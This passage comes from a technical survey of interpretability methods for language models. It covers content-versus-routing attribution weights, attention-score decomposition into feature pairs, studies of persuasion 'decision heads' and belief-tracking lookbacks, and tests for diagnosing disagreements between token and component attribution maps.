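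On the repeated-name task, ranking heads by the size of their activations beats LTP, even though activation size has nothing to do with which name is the answer. Jantsch and colleagues point out that LTP's recovery curve rises much earlier. It exceeds 140% of the original probability with very few components, then dips as opposing components return. They attribute the dip partly to approximation errors and partly to the choice of target. LTP scores components by their effect on the logit of the right name, but the test measures that name's probability, which also rises when a component lowers the logit of the other name. LTP gives no credit to a component that only does this. Starting the backward pass from $u_w - u_f$, the difference between the columns for the two names, would include this effect.

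The component results also vary a lot between models. In Mistral-7B, LTP scored 172.2 on the repeated-name task, compared with 104.5 for attribution patching. In Qwen3-4B, LTP scored only 54.9, compared with 82.5 for activation size. Attribution patching scored highest on both sets of prompts only in GPT-2 Large, whose neurons have no separate gate. It scored 230.7 against 191.1 on Known 1000, and 142.0 against 112.3 on repeated names.

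### The sweep on factual prompts

Jantsch and colleagues then varied $p$ on Known 1000, again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A typical prompt is "Tim Tebow plays in the position of", which the model completes with "quarterback". Token rankings did best with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7. Component rankings did best near 0.2 and worsened sharply at higher values.

Jantsch and colleagues take the two peaks to mean that tokens matter mainly for the content they supply, while the role of a single head or neuron depends mainly on routing. If that is right, any single rule will be wrong for at least one of the two scores. They still keep 0.5 as the default, as a compromise between the peaks. They also argue that the weights should add up to one, so that no credit appears or vanishes where two factors multiply, and that an equal split is the natural choice without knowledge of the task. The weights add up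 to one for any $p$, so the case for 0.5 rests on the equal-split argument and the sweep.

The token peak is weaker evidence for this reading than the component peak. It starts at the balanced setting, where content can already get most of the credit in a head because the softmax rule returns so little. When the weight changes in heads and neurons together, a component peak at 0.2 could mean that queries and keys deserve more credit, that gates do, or both. Which of these is true matters for a comparison with frozen-attention token scores, which omit the routing in attention heads but may treat gates in different ways.

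### Heads and neurons separately

Besides the joint sweep, Jantsch and colleagues varied the heads with the neurons fixed at 0.5, and the neurons with the heads fixed at 0.5. They ran these sweeps on Known 1000 and, in an appendix, on two other tasks. The appendix gives these totals for token rankings on IMDb:

| Content weight $p$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
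| Heads and neurons | 6.5 | 24.8 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Heads only | 6.8 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 32.2 | 28.4 |
| Neurons only | 32.4 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 36.9 | 29.6 | 26.2 |

And for component rankings on the repeated-name task, with a different set of values for $p$:

| Content weight $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 84.1 | 99.7 | 113.0 | 113.5 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 30.0 |
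| Heads only | 54.1 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 70.2 | 87.7 | 57.4 | 29.1 |
| Neurons only | 144.4 | 153.4 | 148.6 | 132.5 | 87.7 | 56.8 | 45.0 |

In the first row of the second table, component rankings again do best at a low content weight, about 0.3, as in the sweep on Known 1000. But the shift comes entirely from the neurons. When only the heads' content weight varies, the component ranking peaks at 0.5. When only the neurons' weight varies, the ranking improves from 87.7 to 153.4 as that weight falls to 0.1. Lowering the heads' weight as well undoes much of the gain, so the combined row reaches only 99.7 at 0.1.

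Token and component rankings do best at nearly the same weight for attention heads. They differ in how the gates should be treated, but token rankings are not very sensitive to that. Changing the neurons' weight between 0.2 and 0.6 moves the token total by only 2 points. On these figures, setting heads to 0.5 and neurons to 0.2 would serve both scores. Compared with the default, the token ranking loses 0.2 points and the component ranking gains 61. Nobody has checked this setting on other prompts, so it needs testing before it can be recommended.

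The distinction between content and routing is also least clear at the gates, because an open gate acts much like a second content factor. Giving the gate more credit therefore doesn't obviously give routing more credit. The table supports the claim that component rankings improve when gates get more credit, but gives much less support to the broader claim that components depend on routing, if routing includes the choice of where to read.

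The two routing rules also differ in accuracy. For a gate, the ratio $\alpha/s$ gives the exact effect of setting its input to zero while the up value stays the same. The softmax rule uses a local slope, which can badly underestimate the effect of large changes in attention. A higher weight on queries and keys may therefore fail to help because LTP estimates their credit poorly, even if they matter a great deal in the model. The best $p$ depends on the model, the rules and the test, so it can't be interpreted as the proportion of the model's computation due to content.

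Routing in the heads still matters a good deal. When the heads' content weight rises from 0.5 to 1, so that queries and keys get no credit, the component total drops by two thirds, from 87.7 to 29.1, while the token total drops by only a quarter. Of the results in the table, this one best fits the authors' reading. We would expect it if some components affect the answer mainly by directing where later heads attend, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small. Freezing attention can therefore leave a token map fairly good on prompts like the film reviews, but may cause a component map to miss many of the important components.

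Putting all the weight on content in both heads and neurons still scores 27.4 on IMDb, compared with 38.3 at a weight of 0.5 and about 1.5 for a random ranking. DePass also freezes attention but scored −15.8 there, so frozen attention alone is unlikely to explain its failure on film reviews. A more likely cause is how DePass divides a neuron's output among the tokens, since it gives a share even to tokens that oppose the neuron's activation.

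Another sweep fixed the weight on the value path at 0.5 and divided the rest between queries and keys. On IMDb, token rankings were best, at 40.1, when queries had nine tenths of the remaining weight. On repeated names, component rankings were best, at 102.0, when keys had four fifths of it, and fell to 49.9 when queries had all of it. The component result is surprising because the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small act through queries. Llama-3.1-8B may solve the task in another way, or its queries may be harder to credit correctly. In either case, weighting queries and keys equally is a convention, as is weighting content and routing equally.

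The appendix sweeps tokens on one task and components on another, so a difference between the tables could come from the task. Only the Known 1000 sweeps cover both tokens and components on the same prompts. All the totals come from replacing items with zeros, which suits LTP because its scores also use zero as the reference. The best weights could change if the reference were an average or an altered prompt.

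The totals for LTP at $p = 0.5$ on IMDb also differ between the main comparison (30.2) and the appendix (38.3), although the model and setting are the same. The reason is unclear. For components on repeated names, the two figures are close, at 86.9 and 87.7. The 8-point gap on IMDb is larger than most differences between neighbouring columns, so the broad shape of a row is more trustworthy than the exact position of its peak.

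### Path length

There is a second possible reason why token rankings need a higher content weight than component rankings. It is an inference from the rules of Jantsch and colleagues, who do not propose it and did not design their experiments to test it.

Information from a token at an earlier position must pass through at least one attention head to reach the answer. In LTP, each step through a value path multiplies the credit by $p$, so two steps multiply it by $p^2$, which is 0.04 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.36 at $p = 0.6$. A component's output at the last position also has a direct path to the logit through the residual stream, with a weight of 1 at every setting. A low $p$ therefore shrinks the credit of earlier tokens much more than the credit of components that write at the last position, and would do so even if tokens and components relied on content to the same degree.

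Lowering $p$ can change the ranking of tokens because it shrinks their scores by different amounts. In "Tim Tebow plays in the position of", the word "of" is at the last position, so it has a direct path with no attention step. At a low $p$, it can overtake "Tebow" for that reason alone. Tokens at earlier positions also differ among themselves. A token that a late head reads directly needs one attention step, while a token whose information first moves to another position needs two. At $p = 0.2$, the extra step divides the second token's content credit by five, regardless of the token's importance.

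The toy example shows the effect on routing credit as well. The earlier head writes into the reading head's query, so its score is $(1-p)/2 \times 0.79$. The cue has to pass through the earlier head's value path too, which multiplies its score by another $p$. (This assumes that the earlier head attends only to the cue, so that its own queries and keys receive nothing.)

| Content weight $p$ | Reading head | Earlier head | Cue token |
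|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3.60 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 3.60 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The head and the cue have the same total effect of 1.6 logits, and in both cases the effect comes through the reading head's routing. Yet the head's score is highest at $p = 0$ and the cue's at $p = 0.5$. If we chose $p$ separately for each map to make this effect most visible, we would pick a lower value for the component map. We might then conclude that the head depends more on routing than the cue does, when the only difference is that the cue is one step further from the answer.

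Some of the appendix results fit this explanation. When the content weight is 0 for the heads and stays at 0.5 for the neurons, the token total on IMDb falls from 38.3 to 6.8, while the component total on repeated names is 54.1, still more than half of its earlier value. The words of a review are all at earlier positions, so they lose every content path to the answer, while components that write at the last position still have their direct path.

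Path length does not explain the large gain from crediting gates, because the two paths through a neuron always have a combined weight of 1, so passing through a neuron loses no credit at any $p$. Nor does it explain why the component ranking gets so much worse when queries and keys receive no credit, since the content weight is then 1 and long content paths carry no penalty. The path-length argument also counts only value steps. At $p = 0.2$, a step through a key has a weight of 0.4, so a token that attracts attention can regain some of the credit it loses through value steps.

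One way to separate the explanations is to keep the value path at a weight of 1 and vary only the weight of the queries and keys. Long content paths would then count in full at every setting. If token scores still peaked at a lower routing weight than component scores, path length could not be the reason. This test may only work for small routing weights, because the weights would no longer add up to one, a condition Jantsch and colleagues introduced partly to stop the effective target from growing out of control as it passes back through the layers. The gates are easier to test because GPT-2 Large has none. A sweep there would vary only the heads, and if the gates lower the peak in Llama, GPT-2 Large's component ranking should do best near 0.5.

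## Finding out why a head looked where it did

Varying the content weight can show that queries and keys should get credit, but not why a particular head attended to one token rather than another. To find that out, we have to explain the attention score itself, which is the match between a query and a key before the softmax.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through the model step by step. The graphs use features instead of neurons, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that is active in few contexts and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "in an acronym". To find features, the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's neuron layers with only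 about a hundred features active at each position.

The nodes of a graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the output logits and a set of error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = c_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $c_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is what each unit of it adds to the target's input. Much of this influence passes through attention heads, so $w$ would change whenever the attention weights changed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the stream. Every $w$ is then a constant for the prompt, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

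The graph has the same limitation as token scores with frozen attention, because it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit, so it shows only that the model said "Sally" because the name came earlier. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

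The omission can also hide a token's influence. A smaller model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the main paths in its graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" has almost no influence on the logit in the graph, and the researchers suspect this is because it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

### Splitting the attention score

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. If we write the streams at the reading position $i$ and the supplying position $j$ as sums of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

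$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_m \sum_n c_{im}\, c_{jn}\; (f_m W_Q)\cdot(f_n W_K) \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $c_{im}$ is its activity at position $i$, and $d$ is the length of the query. Each term measures how much one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raise or lower the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a similar expansion and separates the part that depends only on the model's weights, $(f_m W_Q)\cdot(f_n W_K)$, from the activities, which depend on the prompt.

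A large term doesn't necessarily explain the attention, because the softmax responds only to differences between positions. In the toy example from the first section, the cue raised the attention on token A from 0.5 to 0.9. These scores would produce that result:

| Query side and key side | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|
| General bias towards names, and "this is a name" | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Information from the cue, and a match at A | 2.2 | 0 |
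| Total | 5.2 | 3.0 |

The general bias is the largest term at A, but it is just as large at B, so it does not affect the choice between them. Subtracting the terms at a rival position isolates the 2.2 that does affect it, much as comparison with a foil does for a logit. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, but they still have to look for the important rivals by hand.

We also need to know which heads carried an edge before we can ask why they attended where they did. In the original graphs, an edge could pass through chains of heads in many layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by finding features in the stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each head's share of an edge from feature $n$ at position $j$ to feature $m$ at position $i$ is then

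$$a_{ij}\; c_{jn}\, c_{im}\; (f_n W_V W_O)\cdot f_m$$

This is called the head loading. It takes the attention weight as given, so it measures content. The expansion of $z_{ij}$ explains the weight. The drawback is that the edges now pass through the neurons, which are nonlinear, so an explanation may hold only very close to the original prompt.

### Aunt Sally, step by step

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method fills in two steps that the first graph left out.

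In the earlier step, a group of heads attends from the first "Sally" to "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title before a name" feature in the key. These heads carry over the information that Sally is the name of an aunt.

At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names they can copy. Their attention scores favor names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. The feature written in the earlier step gives "Sally" a high score, and the heads' values then supply the name. The first graph showed only this last part.

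To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from their keys at "Sally", leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because those other heads otherwise compensate.

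In another example, the content is nearly the same in two prompts, and the routing decides the answer. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, much of the input to the decisive features comes from fairly generic noun features on "banana", but different heads carry it. One group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they clash. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. This shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

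### What the same head does elsewhere

An explanation of one attention score applies to one prompt, and the same head may behave differently on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's behaviour over a broad sample of texts. The tool also splits a head's output into pairs of features, one at the position the head reads from and one in what it writes.

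One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a variant of induction called fuzzy induction. Ordinary induction finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. In a poem, this head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The most important feature pair in the attention score is an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, in the query, and a line break after an "ee" sound, in the key. On the output side, a "line break" feature leads to a "say line break" feature. The head copies literally, as an ordinary induction head does, and is unusual only in matching by sound, so a score that covered only the copied content could not distinguish the two.

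Luger and colleagues warn that what a head does on a narrow task rarely matches what it does overall. In earlier work on multiple-choice questions, they found a head that attends to the option the model has marked as correct. When they looked at the texts on which this head is most active, none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find whatever the model is about to mention, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Labeling it an "answer selection head" in a component map would therefore be accurate only for multiple-choice questions.

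They also show why the token a head attends to may not explain why it attends there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had read "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at the position of "a". The later head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong with it, so it attends to the Zambia features at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A map of attention weights would highlight "a" rather than "chikumbuso", the word that explains the attention.

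### How a persuasive passage changes the answer

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of a routing effect. They asked four models factual questions with four options, A to D. Before the options, the user either expressed no preference or argued for a particular wrong answer. On questions a model could answer without the argument, the argument moved it to that wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time, depending on the model.

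Sun and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible, restoring outputs from the neutral prompt. In Llama 3 8B, restoring head 17.24 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next best head. The other models also had one or two such heads, which Sun and colleagues call decision heads.

They then restored only the attention weights and left the values as they were in the persuasive run:

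| Model | Decision head | Whole output restored | Attention weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.24 | +47.3 | +42.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.11 | +65.7 | +56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.19 | +36.4 | +27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.31 | +36.1 | +28.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.29 | +28.4 | +19.9 |

Routing alone therefore produces 70% to 89% of the effect. The rest can come from changed values or from the joint effect of values and weights. These percentages don't divide the head's importance neatly into two parts, because changes in probability aren't additive. They also describe only successful persuasion, since Sun and colleagues kept only cases in which the argument had clearly switched the answer.

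The decision heads copy whichever option they attend to, so the next step was to find out what controls their attention. Sun and colleagues approximated each head's attention scores with one direction for the query, $u_q$, and one for the key, $u_k$:

$$z_j \approx (x_{\text{last}} \cdot u_q)\;\, \kappa \;\, (x_j \cdot u_k)$$

Here $x_{\text{last}}$ is the stream at the last position and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The first two factors are the same for every option and were positive on all the test prompts. The option with the highest value along $u_k$ therefore gets the most attention. The approximation is rough, but on new questions its three highest-scoring tokens overlapped by 75% to 80% with the three the head actually attended to most.

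To test whether this feature controls the answer, Sun and colleagues removed it from all of the decision heads' keys, then added eight standard deviations of it to the key at the end of one option. They targeted each of the four options in turn, so an intervention with no effect would match the target 25% of the time. The model's answer was the target in 56% (Llama), 76% (Gemma), 88% (OLMo) and 90% (Qwen) of cases. Using random directions gave about 25%, as did intervening on the values instead of the keys. The test on values doesn't show that content is unimportant in general, because they had fitted the direction to attention scores.

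Sun and colleagues' last step was to connect the feature to words in the passage. In one prompt, the options are Vasco da Gama, Ferdinand Magellan, Christopher Columbus and Marco Polo, the right answer is Magellan, and the passage praises Columbus as a skilled navigator. When they replaced Columbus's name in the passage with "a person", Llama answered correctly again. They then patched the attention layers' outputs at the option tokens from one version of the prompt into the other. The layers that most affected the answer were mostly several layers before the decision heads, and patching them also changed the routing feature.

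Holding the decision heads' attention fixed during these patches removed most of the effect. Copying only the resulting attention weights into a fresh run restored much of it. These tests show that the earlier layers act largely by changing where the decision heads attend.

The results for individual earlier heads are less clear. In Llama, patching eight of them together closed 72% of the gap between the two versions when the patch came from the persuasive version, and 46% when it came from the other. In Gemma, the figures were 12% and 63%. About 40% of the selected heads' attention from the answer text went to the passage. The name received about six times as much of this attention as its length would predict, but more than half still went to other words in the passage.

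### The two maps of a persuasive prompt

Sun and colleagues did not compute token scores, but their circuit lets us predict what a token map and a head map of the Columbus prompt would show. Suppose we compute a content-only version of each map, using zeros as the reference for tokens, and a second version that compares the prompt with the one that says "a person":

| | Frozen attention / direct contribution | Swap and rerun / total effect |
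|---|---|---|
| "Christopher Columbus" in the passage | Low | High |
| The Columbus option | High | Zero (the same in both prompts) |
| Earlier heads that read the name | Low | High as a group |
| Head 17.24 | Unclear (14 layers follow it) | High |

With frozen attention, the token map would highlight the Columbus option, because the decision head copies from it. The name in the passage would get little credit, because it acts mainly through the decision head's keys. A head map from activation patching would still rank the group of heads that read this name highly. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small produce the same kind of mismatch through queries. To resolve the mismatch in our example, we would explain the decision head's attention score, find the routing feature in its keys, and trace that feature back to the passage.

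### Pointers, addresses and payloads

The persuasion study separates content from routing inside one head. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which the model's answer shows whether a patch changed the content or the routing. The experiments use stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

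They describe the model's solution as a series of lookbacks. In each lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the information that may be needed later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer's query matches the address's key, the head retrieves the payload through its values. The pointer and address are therefore routing, and the payload is content.

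The reference information here is a label for order, such as "first drink" or "second drink". Suppose Bob's drink is beer, Carla's is coffee, and the question is about Carla's. The model should answer "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the stream at the final token from the second story into the first, one layer at a time, in Llama 3 70B:

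| Layer of the patch | Answer in the first story | What the patch carried |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories. The model gives it because the patch made it fetch the first drink, which in this story is beer. If the patch had carried a drink's name instead, the answer would have been "tea", as it was in the later layers. The lookback must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56.

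A similar experiment located the labels stored with the drinks. The second story contained the same sentences in reverse order, so each drink's place in the order changed. Swapping the corresponding vectors at the drink tokens made the model give the other character's drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. These vectors hold the address and payload of an earlier lookback, which retrieves the order label from the names in the question.

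The third experiment shows how ordinary component scores can miss information the model needs. The labels of the characters and containers start at their own tokens, and the model copies them into both the address and the pointer. If we swap the labels at their source, both copies change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same and an ordinary patch would give the labels a score of zero. When Prakash and colleagues held the drink tokens fixed, so that the addresses could not change, the same swap in layers 20 to 34 led to the wrong drink.

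Patching one position can also fail because it breaks a match between that position and another. In stories with a sentence saying that one character can see what the other does, patching only that sentence changed the answer when done at layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those two ranges, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. A map that scores one position at a time would miss the information in those middle layers.

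### Cost and limits

With a hundred active features at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 feature pairs, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. Researchers look at the feature pairs that contribute most, but many weaker ones may matter together. Even in a prompt as simple as "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found several independent matches behind the same attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse, which leaves fewer links to explain, but the explanation then applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

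Features also miss part of the residual stream, and this loss compounds in the attention score. If they capture 90% of what matters in the query and 90% in the key, pairs of features explain only 81% of the score. For a question about the year World War II ended, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully trace how the model worked out which answer was correct, because error nodes hid inputs that came from other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids trained features and extracts a few readable components directly from queries and keys.

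Explanations of single prompts can suggest a rule that is too broad. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the last three digits of a year to the leading "1". The features suggested it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they varied the year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, compared features that could draw on several heads with features tied to one. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that some attention behaviour is spread across heads. As of 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example of this in a real language model. If several heads carry the same edge, it is safer to intervene on them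 together as well as one by one.

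## Diagnosing a disagreement

A token map and a component map of the same prompt may still disagree after we match their targets, references and scales and exclude the opening marker. The split between content and routing is one of at least five possible causes. The token methods are a sensible place to start, because comparing two token maps takes little work.

| Possible cause | Sign | Test | Result that supports it |
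|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of token method | Another token method ranks the words differently | Measure the overlap between all the maps | The token maps differ from each other as much as from the component map |
| Routing | A frozen-attention map misses a word that important heads depend on | Swap a head's attention and values separately | Attention alone produces most of the effect |
| Redundancy | A word matters, but no single head does | Remove heads in groups | The joint effect is much larger than the single effects added up |
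| Displacement | Important heads read from the position of an unimportant word | Keep that word and change an earlier one | The state at that position still changes the answer |
| Units that are too large | A unit scores near zero although its parts are active | Score the parts | Large positive and negative parts cancel |

Several of these can apply to the same prompt, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the rest.

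### Disagreement between token methods

If two token methods disagree with each other as much as either disagrees with the component map, the components may not be the cause of the mismatch. To compare all three maps, we can turn the component map into a ranking of positions by taking the top heads and adding up what they read from each position.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, measured how much token methods disagree. They trained DistilBERT, a small older model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then scored the words of 9,842 examples with six methods, four of which use gradients. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two methods pick the same tokens and 0.5 means they have none in common. Agreement averaged 0.61 over all pairs of methods,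 so on average both methods in a pair picked only 22% of the tokens that at least one of them picked.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods favor certain kinds of words. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", that four of the methods had all selected. The plain gradient method picked the noun in 99% of them, and in about half of those cases input × gradient picked the determiner. For three of the gradient methods, about a tenth of the top four picks were also punctuation. The model is unlikely to rely on punctuation here, because both sentences normally end in a full stop whatever the right answer is.

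Agreement rises to 0.69 if we count whole phrases instead of tokens. However, chance agreement rises too, because a phrase counts as soon as a method picks any word in it. Kamp and colleagues measured this by comparing each method with a shuffled version of its own scores. Chance agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases over the six methods, so it rose by as much as the real agreement did. Grouping words into phrases can still resolve a mismatch over "the" and "ships", but the overlap needs a shuffled baseline.

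More accurate methods on newer models seem to differ less. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 60 wrong answers by Qwen3 models and masked the top-ranked tokens until the model no longer predicted the original wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with frozen-attention LRP and 3.7 with a gradient method. The first two differ mainly in whether they credit attention routing, so that choice made little difference on these prompts. The test is lenient, because the new prediction could also be wrong. AttnLRP also gives routing very little credit when a head is saturated, so the two LRP maps can be similar even when routing matters. Checking for a routing effect therefore requires intervening in the model.

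### Swapping attention and values separately

We can separate routing from content in a single head by replacing either its attention weights or its values with those from an altered prompt of the same length. This takes four runs on the original prompt, in which we change nothing, swap the attention weights, swap the values, or swap both. The last run should give exactly the same result as ordinary activation patching of the head, which is a check on the code.

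If $a$ and $v$ are the original attention weights and values, $a'$ and $v'$ the altered ones, and $f$ the target, the interaction between them is

$$I = f(a,v) - f(a',v) - f(a,v') + f(a',v')$$

In the toy example from the first section, the reading head gives 0.9 of its attention to token A, whose value adds 4 logits per unit of attention, and 0.1 to token B, whose value adds nothing. The logit is 3.6. These are the changes for four altered prompts:

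| Altered prompt | Attention swapped | Values swapped | Both swapped | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue points to B (attention on A falls to 0.1) | −3.2 | 0 | −3.2 | 0 |
| A's value adds only 1 logit | 0 | −2.7 | −2.7 | 0 |
| A's value adds 1 logit and the attention on A falls to 0.5 | −1.6 | −2.7 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| A and B trade values and the cue points to B | −3.2 | −3.2 | 0 | 6.4 |

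In the first row, the head's importance for this pair of prompts comes entirely from routing, that is, from where it attends. A token map computed with attention frozen would leave out the cue, which explains a mismatch with the component map. We can confirm this by swapping the cue in the prompt and rerunning the model. If the cue's score remains low, the head's attention must depend on some other word.

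In the second row, the effect comes entirely from content, so a frozen-attention map should already show the word responsible. If it doesn't, routing in this head doesn't explain the disagreement. In the third row, the single effects add up to a drop of 4.3, but swapping both lowers the logit by only 3.1. The difference of 1.2 is the joint effect.

The last row is the most misleading. The head supplies the whole logit, yet activation patching scores it zero because the attention and the values changed together and still match. The labels in the previous section's stories about two characters behaved the same way. A second altered prompt that changes only one of the two factors solves this problem.

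The persuasion experiments on Llama 3 8B included three of the four runs. The missing run, which restores only the values, would show whether the part of head 17.24's effect that its attention doesn't explain comes from the values themselves or from their interaction with the attention. A logit difference is a better target here than a probability, because the softmax can create an interaction. Later heads and neurons can also create one, which we can check for by calculating the same four numbers for the head's direct contribution. This takes no further runs once we have stored the head's attention and values from both prompts.

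The same test works for a gated neuron, with the gate in place of the attention and the up value in place of the values.

### When no single head matters

Sometimes removing a word changes the answer, but removing any single head barely affects it. Suppose head 1 adds 3 logits to the answer, and head 2 adds 2.5 if we remove head 1 and nothing otherwise. Head 1 has a direct contribution of 3 but a total effect of 0.5, while head 2 scores zero on both. Removing the word they both read lowers the answer's logit by 3, and so does removing both heads.

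Heads can also be redundant without any of them changing its output when another is removed. Suppose two earlier heads each supply half of the signal that makes a reading head put 0.999 of its attention on A. Removing one lowers the attention on A only to 0.97 and the logit by only 0.12. Removing both lowers the attention to 0.5 and the logit by 2.0.

Removing the heads together reveals both kinds of redundancy. We can tell them apart by removing one head while holding the other at its original output. In the first example, the drop grows from 0.5 to 3 because the backup head can no longer compensate. In the second, it stays at 0.12 because the other head's output does not change when the first is removed. If removing a large group of heads also has little effect, the word probably influences the output by another route.

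A head can have a high direct contribution but a low total effect because a backup compensates when we remove it, or because a later component cancels its output. We can distinguish these cases in the normal run, where a cancelling component has a negative direct contribution, while a backup contributes almost nothing until we remove the head.

The heads that take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small are backups of this kind. McGrath and colleagues described the same behaviour in 2023 as the Hydra effect. Ferrando and colleagues, who also cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, call it self-repair and warn that it makes a component's role hard to infer from an intervention. Methods that only read an unmodified run, such as direct logit attribution, can't trigger self-repair.

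Passages of text can be redundant too. In Llama 2 7B, Dutta and colleagues found several parallel paths that write the answer while the model reasons step by step. Each path collects information from a different passage, such as the question, the examples or the reasoning so far. Removing one passage may change the answer little, so it can get a low token score even though the model uses it.

### Different components on similar prompts

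Redundancy also means that a search for important components can return a different set each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five Pythia models with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mix of all four. For each of the five conditions, the researchers ran the search three times with fresh words.

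The search method, ACDC, tests each connection between components and removes it if doing so barely changes the output. The remaining connections form a circuit. The table shows the share of connections that two circuits have in common. The last column covers connections found in only one condition. It compares how much they raise accuracy in the other conditions with how much they raise it in their own, when added to the connections that all five conditions share.

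| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain elsewhere relative to own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Two searches in the 1.4B model share only 39% of their connections even when the words come from the same frequency band. Changing the band lowers this overlap only slightly, so most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency. Within a band, the circuits also work almost equally well on each other's prompts. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions are together nearly as accurate as a full circuit.

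In the 1.4B model, however, the circuits transfer better in one direction than the other. Circuits found with rarer words reach 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with common words reach only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of connections in the circuits for rare words. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, connections specific to one condition again help almost equally in the others (94% to 99%), but the circuits for rare words are not consistently larger.

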